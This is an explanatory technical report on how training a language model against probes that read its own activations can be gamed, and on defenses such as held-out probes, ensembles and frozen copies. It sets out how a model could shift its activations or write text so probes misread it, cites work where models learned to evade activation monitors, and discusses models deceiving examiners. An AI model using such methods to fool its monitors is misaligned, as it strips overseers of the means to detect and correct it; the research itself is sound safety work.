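# Defenses against gaming a reward read from a model's own activations: held-out probes, ensembles, retraining and frozen encoders

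## How a reward read from activations works, and how training can game it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word fragment (a token) at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Some combinations of these numbers track properties that people care about, such as whether a statement in the text is true. A developer who can measure such a property inside a model can also train the model to raise the measurement, but the measurement may then rise without the text getting any better.

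### Activations, probes and AUC

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a concept such as "this claim is false" from activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation h by a fixed weight, add up the products and add a constant b to get the score w·h + b. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in four open models, whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Training took 450 labelled prompts, and scoring a new prompt takes one matrix multiplication.

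A linear probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weight vector w. An activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The four probes that Tsatsos trained reached 0.88 to 0.93 on prompt types absent from their training data, so they ranked about nine in ten pairs correctly. AUC measures only ranking, not where to set the threshold between "safe" and "unsafe". When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

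### Training on what a probe reads

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. At each step, an algorithm called backpropagation works backward through the layers to compute the *gradient*, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower some target quantity. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned to produce text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate texts from a dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, the model (called the policy) writes its own texts, each text receives a number called the reward, and the update makes high-reward texts more probable.

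A *self-read reward* is a training reward that a probe computes from the activations of the model being trained, or of a copy of it. One reason to use it is that it can cost much less than having a stronger model grade the outputs. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. They spent roughly $3,800 on computing rewards with probes, and estimated that having a stronger model check each attempt with web search would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps. Another reason is that a model's activations can carry information that its answers do not. When Prasad and colleagues chose the best of 256 attempted corrections, using probe scores worked better than using Gemma's own written ratings, by nearly 15 percentage points.

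*Readout gaming* happens when the probe's score rises but the behavior it was meant to measure does not improve. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

### A two-number example

Suppose an activation holds just two numbers. Honest text produces (2, 1), false text produces (−1, 3), and the probe uses the first number as its honesty score, so honest text scores 2 and false text scores −1. A model that writes each kind half the time averages a score of 0.5.

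Training can raise that average by changing what the model writes. The average is 1.7 when nine in ten texts are honest and 2 when all of them are. Training can also raise it without changing the writing, by adding (3, 0) to the activation of false text.

| | Honest text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the shift | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Old probe (first number) | 2 | −1 |
| Activation after the shift | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
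| Old probe (first number) | 2 | 2 |
| Fresh probe (second number) | 1 | 3 |

After the shift the average score is 2, the same as for a perfectly honest model, although half of the texts are still false. The old probe's AUC has dropped from 1.0 to 0.5. This is a *representation shift*, in which the same text produces different activations and an old probe misreads them. The second number still distinguishes true text from false, so a *fresh probe*, which a researcher trains from scratch on the activations of the model after training, would use it to separate the two without error. A fresh probe would fail only if training had changed the second number as well, for instance by adding (3, −2) to the activations of false text, which would make them identical to those of true text. The model would then also have lost the distinction at that layer, and any later computation that relied on it would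 work less well.

### Where the pressure comes from

The two ways of raising the score correspond to two terms in the gradient. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x and R(x) the reward, which a probe reads from the live model. The expected reward is

J = E[R(x)] = Σ p(x) R(x),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Both p and R depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives

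∇J = Σ R(x) ∇p(x) + Σ p(x) ∇R(x).

Since ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x), both sums are again averages over the texts that the model writes:

∇J = E[R(x) ∇log p(x)] + E[∇R(x)].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for any quantity that depends on the weights both directly and through sampling. The term E[R ∇log p], here called the writing term, changes which texts the model writes. The term E[∇R], here called the activation term, changes the activations that the same text produces. For a linear probe, the activation term pushes the activation of every sampled text along w, the only direction the probe measures.

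The two-number example shows how the terms interact. Let q be the share of honest texts and d the amount that training has added to the first number of false text. Then

J = 2q + (1 − q)(−1 + d).

Raising q improves J at the rate 3 − d, and raising d improves it at the rate 1 − q. At the start, with q at one half and d at zero, these rates are 3 and 0.5. As the shift d grows, the incentive to write honestly shrinks, and it disappears at d = 3. Raising d further still improves J as long as any false text remains, and beyond 3, false text gets a higher reward than honest text. A model that already writes only honest text gains nothing from shifting the activation of false text, because it never produces any. These rates don't determine which change comes first, since moving q and moving d may take very different amounts of change in the weights.

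Training methods differ in which term they use. If the developer puts the probe's score into the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and backpropagates through the probe, training uses the activation term. Standard policy-gradient training, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning of language models, omits it. Schulman and colleagues point out that the writing term needs only the reward's values on sampled texts, not its derivative, so the software treats each reward as a plain number. For an ordinary reward, such as one from a program that checks a sum, this omission loses nothing, because the checker does not depend on the model's weights and ∇R is zero. For a reward read from the live model, it leaves out part of the true gradient. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda also distinguishes differentiating through a probe from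 adding its score to a reward, and considers it an open question how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. Reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model makes the activation term zero, so, according to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), the trained model cannot gain by shifting the activations the probe reads.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both routes on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. In their supervised runs, they added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss and let gradients flow through the frozen probe. The texts came from a dataset, so the model could lower the penalty only by changing its activations, not by writing different text. In their preference runs, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the probe's scores identified the least and most toxic. Training then raised the probability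 of the less toxic answer relative to the more toxic one. The probe was used only for this ranking, which was finished before training began, so training could not reward any later shift in the activations.

It is easy to be wrong about which term a piece of software applies. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examined another quantity with the same double dependence, the KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Tang and Munos found open-source projects and published pseudocode that differentiate a sampled estimate of the divergence, which computes only the direct part of its gradient. For the simplest estimate, that part averages to zero, so the penalty the developers believed they were applying has no systematic effect. To keep gradients out of a probe, a developer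 has to tell the software to treat the score as a constant (a "stop-gradient"), and an outsider has to read the code to know whether that happened.

### Three different failures

**Representation shift under direct pressure.** This is the d of the example, where the reward or loss itself pushes the activations to where the probe misreads them. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post, argues that this should happen easily, but reports no measurements. Its argument is that cheating on a task is a complicated behavior with traces all over the network, whereas a linear probe reads a single direction, and gradient descent can rotate one direction far sooner than it can rebuild the behavior. The supervised runs of Wehner and Fritz show a mild version. After fine-tuning without the penalty, the probe's AUC was 0.974. With the penalty on that same probe, its AUC was 0.942, while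 fresh probes reached 0.973, which suggests that the information was still there but the old probe read it less well. Each condition had only a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy.

Training changes a model's activations even when no probe contributes to the reward. Tsatsos measured this effect in models that had not been trained against his probes. He took each probe from a base model and applied it unchanged to two successors, one trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and one tuned for chat by its developer. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC on the same test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the reasoning models, directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. Much of the rotation seems to have been in directions the probe does not read. Even a large shift in activations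 therefore does not prove that a probe has failed.

Ordinary training can also degrade probes. In Wehner and Fritz's preference runs, probes did worst in the control condition, where a text classifier chose the preferred answers without any probe. The AUC of probes fitted before training fell to 0.866, and that of probes fitted after training fell to 0.770. Part of this drop may be an artifact, because toxic answers had become rare and an AUC estimated from few positive examples is unstable.

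How much reinforcement learning changes activations varies from run to run. Tsatsos left models trained this way out of his study because the ones available for his base models had hardly changed. For the same prompt, their activations before and after training differed in direction by at most about one degree. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a run in which the weights changed by only about 0.03%, but the relative change in the activations grew with depth to about 0.25 at the last layer. Training would therefore have changed the input to a late-layer probe much more than the input to an early-layer probe, which would have stayed nearly the same.

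In **text-level gaming**, the model writes text that the probe misjudges, and its representations need not shift. The example can include a third kind of text, which is false but written like an encyclopedia, and for which the starting model already computes (3, 3). This text scores 3, more than honest text does, so the writing term alone will make it more common. A frozen copy of the model would give it the same score. A second probe that happened to read the second number would class it with the false texts.

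The room for this failure depends on how much a probe detects beyond surface style, and results for the probes Tsatsos trained were mixed. On prompts written so that alarming words occur in both classes, their AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the characters of the text. On prompts from another source, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes missed 19% to 41% of the toxic prompts at their default threshold. These probes judged user requests rather than a model's own claims, but errors at that rate would leave plenty of bad text for a model to drift towards during training.

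A developer can tell these failures apart with two comparisons. The first is to run the trained model's texts through both the starting model and the trained model. If only the trained model's activations score well, the representation has shifted. If both score well but an independent judge still finds the texts bad, the gaming is in the text. The second comparison is to repeat the training without the probe. Any shift in that control run is a side effect of training, and any further shift in the original run comes from the pressure on the probe. Wehner and Fritz's figures of 0.974 and 0.942 should be read this way.

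### What it means for a defense to hold

Whether a defense "holds" or "breaks" can depend on how much optimization is applied, and studies measure that amount differently. The simplest measure is the number of training steps. Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps. Most of the improvement had come by step 300, but the share of errors that the model properly corrected was still rising at the end, and they say that further optimization could change the outcome. Such a result is a lower bound on how much training the defense can withstand, and it does not carry over to a run with a different learning rate or batch size.

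Distance from the starting model is easier to compare between runs. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which Tang and Munos write as E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], where π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and the average is over texts y that the trained model writes. A *KL penalty* subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, and for a fixed reward r the best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). In the two-number example with β = 1, honest text scores 3 points more than false text, so the odds of honest writing rise from 1:1 to about 20:1, or 95% honest. Once the activation of false text has shifted by (3, 0), the scores are equal and the odds return to 1:1. The best policy then writes exactly as the starting model did, at a KL divergence of zero. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a probe is intact, because KL divergence measures output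 probabilities, and activations can move while later layers compensate. The nominal β is even weaker evidence because of the coding errors that Tang and Munos describe.

AUC after training is a more direct check, but its meaning depends on which probe is tested. The probe that supplied the reward is the most likely to have got worse. A *held-out probe*, which is used only for checking and never in training, indicates whether the damage has spread beyond that one direction. A fresh probe indicates whether the concept is still linearly readable. If held-out probes fail and fresh ones succeed, the model has moved the information. If fresh ones fail too, the model may have lost the information or stored it in a form that no linear probe can read.

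However, a high AUC does not rule out gaming. In the example, adding (3, 0) to the activations of both honest and false text raises every score by 3 but preserves the ranking, so the AUC stays perfect. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something like this happened in their runs, with training lowering all toxicity scores but leaving their order much the same. The activation term rewards such a uniform shift, but the writing term does not, because adding a constant to every reward leaves that term's expected value unchanged, as Schulman and colleagues show.

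The remaining measure is the gap between the probe's score and behavior measured by other means, which comes closest to the definition of readout gaming. Wehner and Fritz had a separate text classifier judge answers to 100 toxic prompts. The probe penalty lowered the toxic share from 38% to 35%, a difference of three answers, which is too few to establish that behavior improved. Prasad and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, as the grader and found 10% fewer false claims in the trained model's ordinary long answers. But Gemini had also produced the labels used to train the probes. If it misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the same mistake, and a model that exploits it would look improved on both measures. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand for this reason, though hand audits cover only a sample.

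## Keeping some probes, or all of them, out of training

An audit needs a measure that training has not optimized. A developer can guarantee one by keeping all readings of the model's activations out of training and using probes only to inspect the finished model. A looser policy uses some probes in the reward and reserves others for the inspection.

### The case for using internal readings only as a test

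Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the strict case for keeping probes out of training in a 2022 essay on why he expects attempts to align advanced AI to fail. In the 2025 edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" favors better thoughts but also bad thoughts that the detector misses: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He also warns that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people examining it, so good behavior in tests would not prove that it is safe. If he is right, internal readings matter most when the outputs look fine, and a developer who trains on those readings may lose the only check that could have exposed the deception.

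In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave this kind of training its popular name, "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion about the company that developed Prasad and colleagues' probe rewards, raises the objection that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. One participant adds that the pressure goes into the parts of the model that people don't know about or don't fully understand.

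An example from Matt MacDermott, retold in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, shows how training against a test can make it uninformative. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) Suppose a developer could train 100 models by different recipes, and only 10 would be aligned, meaning they pursue what their developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so 9 of the 10 aligned models pass and so do 9 of the other 90. If the developer discards every model that fails, a model picked from the remaining 18 has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% without the test. Now suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, and a small change in the weights is enough to evade the test. All 100 models learn to pass, but still only 10 are aligned, so passing gives no information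 about whether a model is aligned.

This result assumes that evading the test takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming aligned. If the reverse were true, the penalty could do better than the filter. The result also depends on the quality of the test. MacDermott grants that if 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass, a pass would raise the chance that a model was aligned to just 2%.

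*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment in which Bronson Schoen argues for the strict policy of keeping all probes out of training. A developer who trains on behavior can still inspect the chain of thought that leads to it, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still inspect the activations that produce it. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing further upstream to inspect. If a probe stops raising alarms after it is used in training, Schoen sees an obvious possibility that the activations now hide the behavior. The developer then can't tell whether the behavior is gone or only hidden, which makes it hard to improve the method by trial and error. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method until somebody shows that it causes concealment, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

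### Training on one measure and reserving another

A weaker rule, which other writers credit to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, allows a developer to train on one measure of alignment if it keeps another in reserve and trains on nothing even remotely similar to the reserved one. The rule forbids using up every reliable measure but doesn't put any particular measure off limits, since all alignment training uses some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants.

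Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the loss of a test set the strongest concern about training on internals, but he objects to treating all internal readings as one tool that either survives or breaks. In his reply to Schoen, he suggests that if linear probes fail, non-linear ones may still work, and that if training ruins probes for one concept, probes for other concepts may be fine. He also mentions activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He offers these as possibilities, not findings, and allows that all of it might prove fragile. He argues that nobody can settle the matter just by classing a method as a reading of internals, since final answers and written reasoning both look like outputs, yet training on the reasoning turned out to carry a danger of its own.

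Nanda also doubts that the test set is worth much yet. When he wrote, he trusted no existing lie detector, and he regarded the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) as experimental. He thought researchers had not shown any important use for model internals apart from probes that catch misuse. If so, a developer loses little today if training makes the test unreliable, because no decision depends on it. But a detector too unreliable for auditing is also a doubtful source of reward, and Nanda's argument weakens as the tools improve.

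*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, also rejects a single rule for every measure, because some are more useful held out of training and others are more useful in it. The choice of which measures to hold out determines how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards and how much it costs to retrain.

Kokotajlo's rule therefore depends on what counts as "similar". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats similarity as a matter of degree, based on how often the evaluation measure fails in the same cases as the training measure. Two measures can fail in the same cases from the start, for instance because both learned from labels with the same mistakes. They can also start with different weaknesses, but training against one makes the other less reliable. A developer could measure the second effect by training against one of several detectors,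 then recording how much the bad behavior declined and how much worse the other detectors became at finding what remained.

### A held-out probe in the two-number example

In the two-number example, honest text produces the activation (2, 1), false text produces (−1, 3), and the training probe has weights (1, 0). Suppose the developer also held out a probe with weights (0.8, −0.6). It scores honest text 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 and false text −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6, a gap of 3.6. Adding (3, 0) to the activation of false text makes the training probe score it the same as honest text, and raises its held-out score to 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. The held-out probe still separates the two texts, but the gap shrinks to 1.2, a third of its original size.

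How much the held-out probe loses depends on the angle θ between its weight vector and the training probe's. If both vectors have length 1, moving an activation a distance d along one changes the other probe's score by d cos θ. Here d is 3 and the cosine is 0.8, so the held-out probe loses 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A probe with weights (0.25, −0.97) has a cosine of 0.25 with the training probe and loses only 0.75. The table converts these gaps into AUC, assuming each text's score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1.

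| Probe | Gap before shift | Gap after shift | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training probe (1, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Similar held-out probe (0.8, −0.6) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Less similar held-out probe (0.25, −0.97) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

In practice, the similar probe would do worse than its AUC of 0.80 suggests. Suppose that before training the developer set its threshold at −0.8, halfway between the scores of honest and false text. After the shift, typical false text scores −0.2 and passes as honest, although it still ranks below honest text. On the less similar probe, the shifted false text scores −2.4, below the halfway point of about −1.8, so that probe still flags it.

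The reward keeps rising with the shift as long as any false text remains, so training can continue to a shift of 4.5, where the similar probe's gap also closes. The less similar probe's gap closes only at a shift of almost 11.

The same difference matters for text-level gaming. False encyclopedia-style text with activation (3, 3) scores 0.6 on the similar probe, well above its threshold, but −2.2 on the less similar one, below its threshold.

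In a real model, a low cosine between two probes is weaker evidence that they will fail independently. If some activation values always rise and fall together, two probes can weight different values and still give nearly the same scores. Two probes trained on the same faulty labels can also misjudge the same texts, whatever their cosine.

### How to run the check

The developer splits the labelled examples before fitting any probe, so that the training and held-out probes share no text. Ideally the labels come from different sources too. The held-out probes should also read different layers from the training probes. In most language models each layer adds its output to its input, so a shift at one layer carries forward, and a probe just above it may fail along with the training probe. A probe at an earlier layer avoids that particular shift, but training changes the weights of early layers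 as well. Using a different type of probe, such as a small non-linear network, adds variety that new data alone may not provide.

Before training, the developer records each held-out probe's AUC and its error rate at a fixed threshold. After training, the developer repeats both measurements on the trained model and on the control model trained without the probe.

The developer must not use the held-out score to choose which checkpoint to keep (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training). Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true held-out AUC of 0.90, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of the 20 readings will average about 0.96, so a developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate the AUC by about 0.06 on average. If the checkpoints differ, the choice favors any whose activations happen to fool the held-out probe. Over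 many runs, this selection acts as a training signal, although a slower one than a gradient. The developer can avoid these problems by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by choosing the checkpoint with another set of probes and looking at the held-out score only once.

MacDermott's filter also selects on a test, but it discards whole models and draws the next recipe without regard to why the last one failed. A passing model then has the same 50% chance of being aligned however many others failed before it, but this no longer holds once the developer adjusts the recipe after each failure. The filter also doesn't help if no recipe on the list produces an aligned model, because ten misaligned models, each with a 10% chance of passing, will yield at least one pass 65% of the time.

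A developer with many tools can therefore train on very few, consult some others while designing the training method, and keep the best ones only for detecting problems. If one of these held-out probes detects a problem, adding it to the reward means it can no longer serve as an independent check. The developer can instead go back to an earlier checkpoint or training recipe. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the chance of doing better on the next attempt depends on how far back the developer goes and how much the failed audit revealed about the cause. MIRI is also pessimistic here, arguing in its essay that knowing a moderately capable system is planning to kill people does not enable anyone to build a more capable one that isn't.

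### Held-out probes in training against toxicity

In October 2025, Wehner and Fritz published runs of both preference and supervised training that included held-out probes. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the chat version rarely gives toxic answers. The prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. A separate text classifier labelled each answer as toxic or not.

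Each probe was a linear classifier that read activations at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and was trained on its own 500 examples. One or ten probes supplied the training signal for the model. Two others were held out, and after training Wehner and Fritz fitted two fresh probes to the changed model. The held-out probes had different data from the training probes, but shared their layer, type and source of labels. Ten probes fitted this way had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, which Wehner and Fritz take as a sign of real diversity, though it does not protect against mistakes in the shared labels.

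**Preference training.** The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, π and π_ref are again the trained and starting models, and β was 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz generated pairs from 10,000 prompts and used 70% of them for training. In the control condition the text classifier chose the pairs. In the other two, one probe chose them, or ten probes did so by their average toxicity estimate.

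| What chose the pairs | Toxic answers | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The starting model gave toxic answers to 23% of the 100 test prompts, so all three conditions seem to have reduced toxicity. With so few prompts, the reductions in the two probe conditions are only about one and a half times their standard error. Held-out probes did better after training on probe-chosen pairs than after training on classifier-chosen ones. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to favor low-scoring answers over high-scoring ones encourages it to keep the features that separate them, but they did not test this explanation.

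The training probes kept working for a simpler reason. They had scored the pairs on the starting model before DPO began, so a shift in representations could not earn any reward. These figures do not show how well a held-out probe would work if another probe kept scoring the model as it trained.

The advantage over the text classifier is also uncertain. If the AUC of 0.866 comes from the same 100 answers as the toxicity rate, it is based on only 11 toxic answers, and a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the difference from the one-probe result. The classifier had also removed the most toxicity, and the toxic answers that remained may have been the hardest to recognize.

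In supervised training, the model learned to imitate 10,000 toxic comments. The loss included the probe's toxicity estimate with a weight λ of 1, so the model could lower its loss by shifting its representations. Wehner and Fritz have in mind a developer who wants a model to learn the information in an unfiltered dataset but not its tone. When there were ten probes, training used them one at a time in a fixed order.

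| Penalty | Toxic answers | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With one probe, the training probe's AUC was 0.032 lower than in the run without a penalty, and the held-out AUC was 0.010 lower. This fits the two-number example, which predicts that the damage spreads to similar probes but is smaller there. However, the AUC of fresh probes was 0.015 higher than without the penalty, and there is no obvious reason why the penalty would make toxicity easier to read. If that increase is noise, noise could also account for the whole held-out loss.

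AUC also doesn't change when all toxicity scores drop by the same amount, so it would not have revealed such a drop. Every comment in the training data was toxic, so lowering the score of all text reduced the penalty as much as lowering the score of toxic text alone. Wehner and Fritz report that refitting the threshold to a lower value restores much of the accuracy. A probe still using its old threshold would have missed more toxic text than its AUC suggests.

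The penalty hardly changed the behavior itself. Wehner and Fritz compared ways of combining ten probes as they raised λ from 1 to 1,000. Using the probes in a fixed order gave toxicity rates between 32% and 37%, with no steady decline as the penalty grew. Averaging the ten estimates gave 36% to 42%, and picking a probe at random for each batch gave 38% to 41%. The rates are also noisy. Training without a penalty gave 40% in this comparison but 38% in the main results, and the fixed order with λ = 1 gave 37% here but 35% there. These two-point differences are nearly as large as the three-point benefit attributed to the penalty in the main results.

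General language ability held up. After both kinds of training, the models with probes predicted Wikipedia text about as well as those without.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that held-out probes add little when a developer can fit new ones after training. That advice suits toxicity, because a text classifier can easily label the trained model's new answers. Deception is harder to recognize from text, so the labels for a new probe may not exist, which makes a probe fitted before training more valuable. A model may still evade that probe, however. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that models they had trained to hide from some activation monitors also evaded monitors not used in that training.

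The toxicity results come from single runs on a model with about a billion parameters and use only two held-out probes. Wehner and Fritz also say they cannot tell whether preference training removed the toxic reasoning or only made the answers polite, leaving the reasoning in the activations where probes could still detect it.

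## Training against many probes at once

A held-out probe can reveal damage only after training has caused it. To prevent it, developers use an ensemble, a group of probes that all contribute to the reward. If two probes measure the concept in different ways, a change to the model that wrongly raises one score should leave the other low, so the change earns little extra reward. An ensemble of linear probes takes little extra compute because the model computes its activations once and each added probe requires only one more weighted sum.

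### Ways to combine the scores

The usual rules come from work on *reward models*, separate networks that learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn k scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ R_i
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the scores
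- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Wehner and Fritz also tried using one probe per batch (the group of texts in one training step), in turn.

In the two-number example, honest text produces (2, 1), plain false text produces (−1, 3), and encyclopedia-style false text produces (3, 3). Suppose the reward combines the original probe (1, 0) with the similar probe (0.8, −0.6), and λ is 0.5.

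| Reward | Honest text | Plain false text | Encyclopedia-style false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (1, 0) alone | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Probe (0.8, −0.6) alone | 1.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.5 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.4 | −2.1 | 1.1 |

The encyclopedia-style text still has a higher mean score than honest text, because one probe scores it one point higher and the other only 0.4 lower. Honest text scores higher under the worst case and the disagreement penalty. It would also have the higher mean if the less similar probe (0.25, −0.97) replaced the second one, at 0.77 against 0.42 for the encyclopedia-style text.

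Averaging has a particular weakness with linear probes, because the mean of their scores equals the score of one linear probe with their averaged weights. The ensemble therefore still measures only one direction, though probably a better one than any member does. Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores reduces this problem slightly, because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the raw score becomes more extreme.

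Training against the probes one at a time in a fixed order is nearly equivalent to training against their average, because the small updates from each probe add up over a full cycle to about the same change. The fixed order itself therefore probably doesn't explain the slightly lower toxicity that Wehner and Fritz measured with it.

Under the worst-case rule, only the lowest score counts, so raising any other score doesn't increase the reward. The rule needs scores on a common scale, because a probe that always scores two points below the rest would set the reward alone. Reward models have this problem because human comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a training term that pulled their reward models' scores toward zero.

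With the disagreement penalty, raising one probe's score can lower the reward. The reward changes with R_i at the rate (1/k)[1 − 2λ(R_i − mean)], which is negative once R_i is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. When λ is 0.5, that threshold is one point. The encyclopedia-style text's higher score is 1.2 points above the mean, so raising it further would lower the reward.

None of these rules protects against a change that raises all the scores together. Adding c to every score raises the mean and the minimum by c and leaves the variance unchanged.

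### How far the activations must move

In the two-number example, a shift of 3 makes plain false text score as well as honest text on the first probe. The smallest shift that matches honest text on both probes is (3, −2), which has a length of 3.6, so the second probe adds only a fifth to the distance.

More generally, suppose k probes have weight vectors w₁, …, w_k that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The shift c(w₁ + … + w_k) changes every score by c, and by Pythagoras's theorem its length is √(k c²) = c√k. No shorter shift does this, because movement outside these k directions adds length without changing any score. The required shift is therefore about 3.2c long for ten probes and 10c for a hundred.

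Real probes are not perpendicular, which makes the shift shorter still. If every pair has cosine g, the required length is

c √( k / (1 + (k − 1)g) ).

The ten toxicity probes of Wehner and Fritz had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33. The formula gives a length of 1.75c, so changing all ten scores takes 1.75 times as much movement as changing one. Adding more such probes never raises the length above c/√g, which is 2c here.

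These distances are small compared with the spread of the activations. If an activation holds 4,000 numbers, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it typically lies about 63 units from the average activation. Closing a gap of 3 units on each of ten perpendicular probes takes a shift of about 9.5 units.

The difficulty of fooling the probes depends both on how far the activations must move and on whether the model's weights can produce that shift without disrupting later layers. A larger ensemble may rule out the changes that training would have found first. But ten probes still leave thousands of perpendicular directions in which the model can keep the distinction between true and false text, so they don't force it to either lose that distinction or be honest.

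### Errors that the probes share

In text-level gaming the activations need not shift at all, and an ensemble helps only if its members misjudge different texts. Suppose each probe's error has variance s, and the errors of any two probes have correlation r. The variance of the mean error is the sum of k variances of s and k(k − 1) covariances of rs, divided by k², which simplifies to

rs + (1 − r)s/k.

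Adding probes shrinks only the second term. With r = 0.5, ten probes have an error variance of 0.55s, and no number of probes can bring it below 0.5s. Ten probes with independent errors would reach 0.1s.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, derives the same kind of limit for accuracy. If each classifier is right 84% of the time, the paper's formula gives a combined accuracy of 99.9% for ten uncorrelated classifiers. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined accuracy is 91% for ten classifiers and 92% for an unlimited number.

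Optimization makes the ensemble's remaining error more important because it favors texts that the ensemble overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes a model that writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the probes' average error has variance v and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the ensemble overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt. Using ten probes with r = 0.5 lowers this limit, but at 1,000 answers it is still as high as the limit for a single probe at about 45.

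Disagreement between probes doesn't reveal errors they all share either. If every probe scores encyclopedia-style text one point too high, the scores are the same as if that text really were one point more honest. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and their result applies to every rule above, since each uses only the scores. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

Afrin and Shihab also show that random noise in that outside measure looks like an error that all the judges share, so a developer who estimates r against imperfect labels will tend to overestimate it. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, but good pairs are hard to find. Two learned judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

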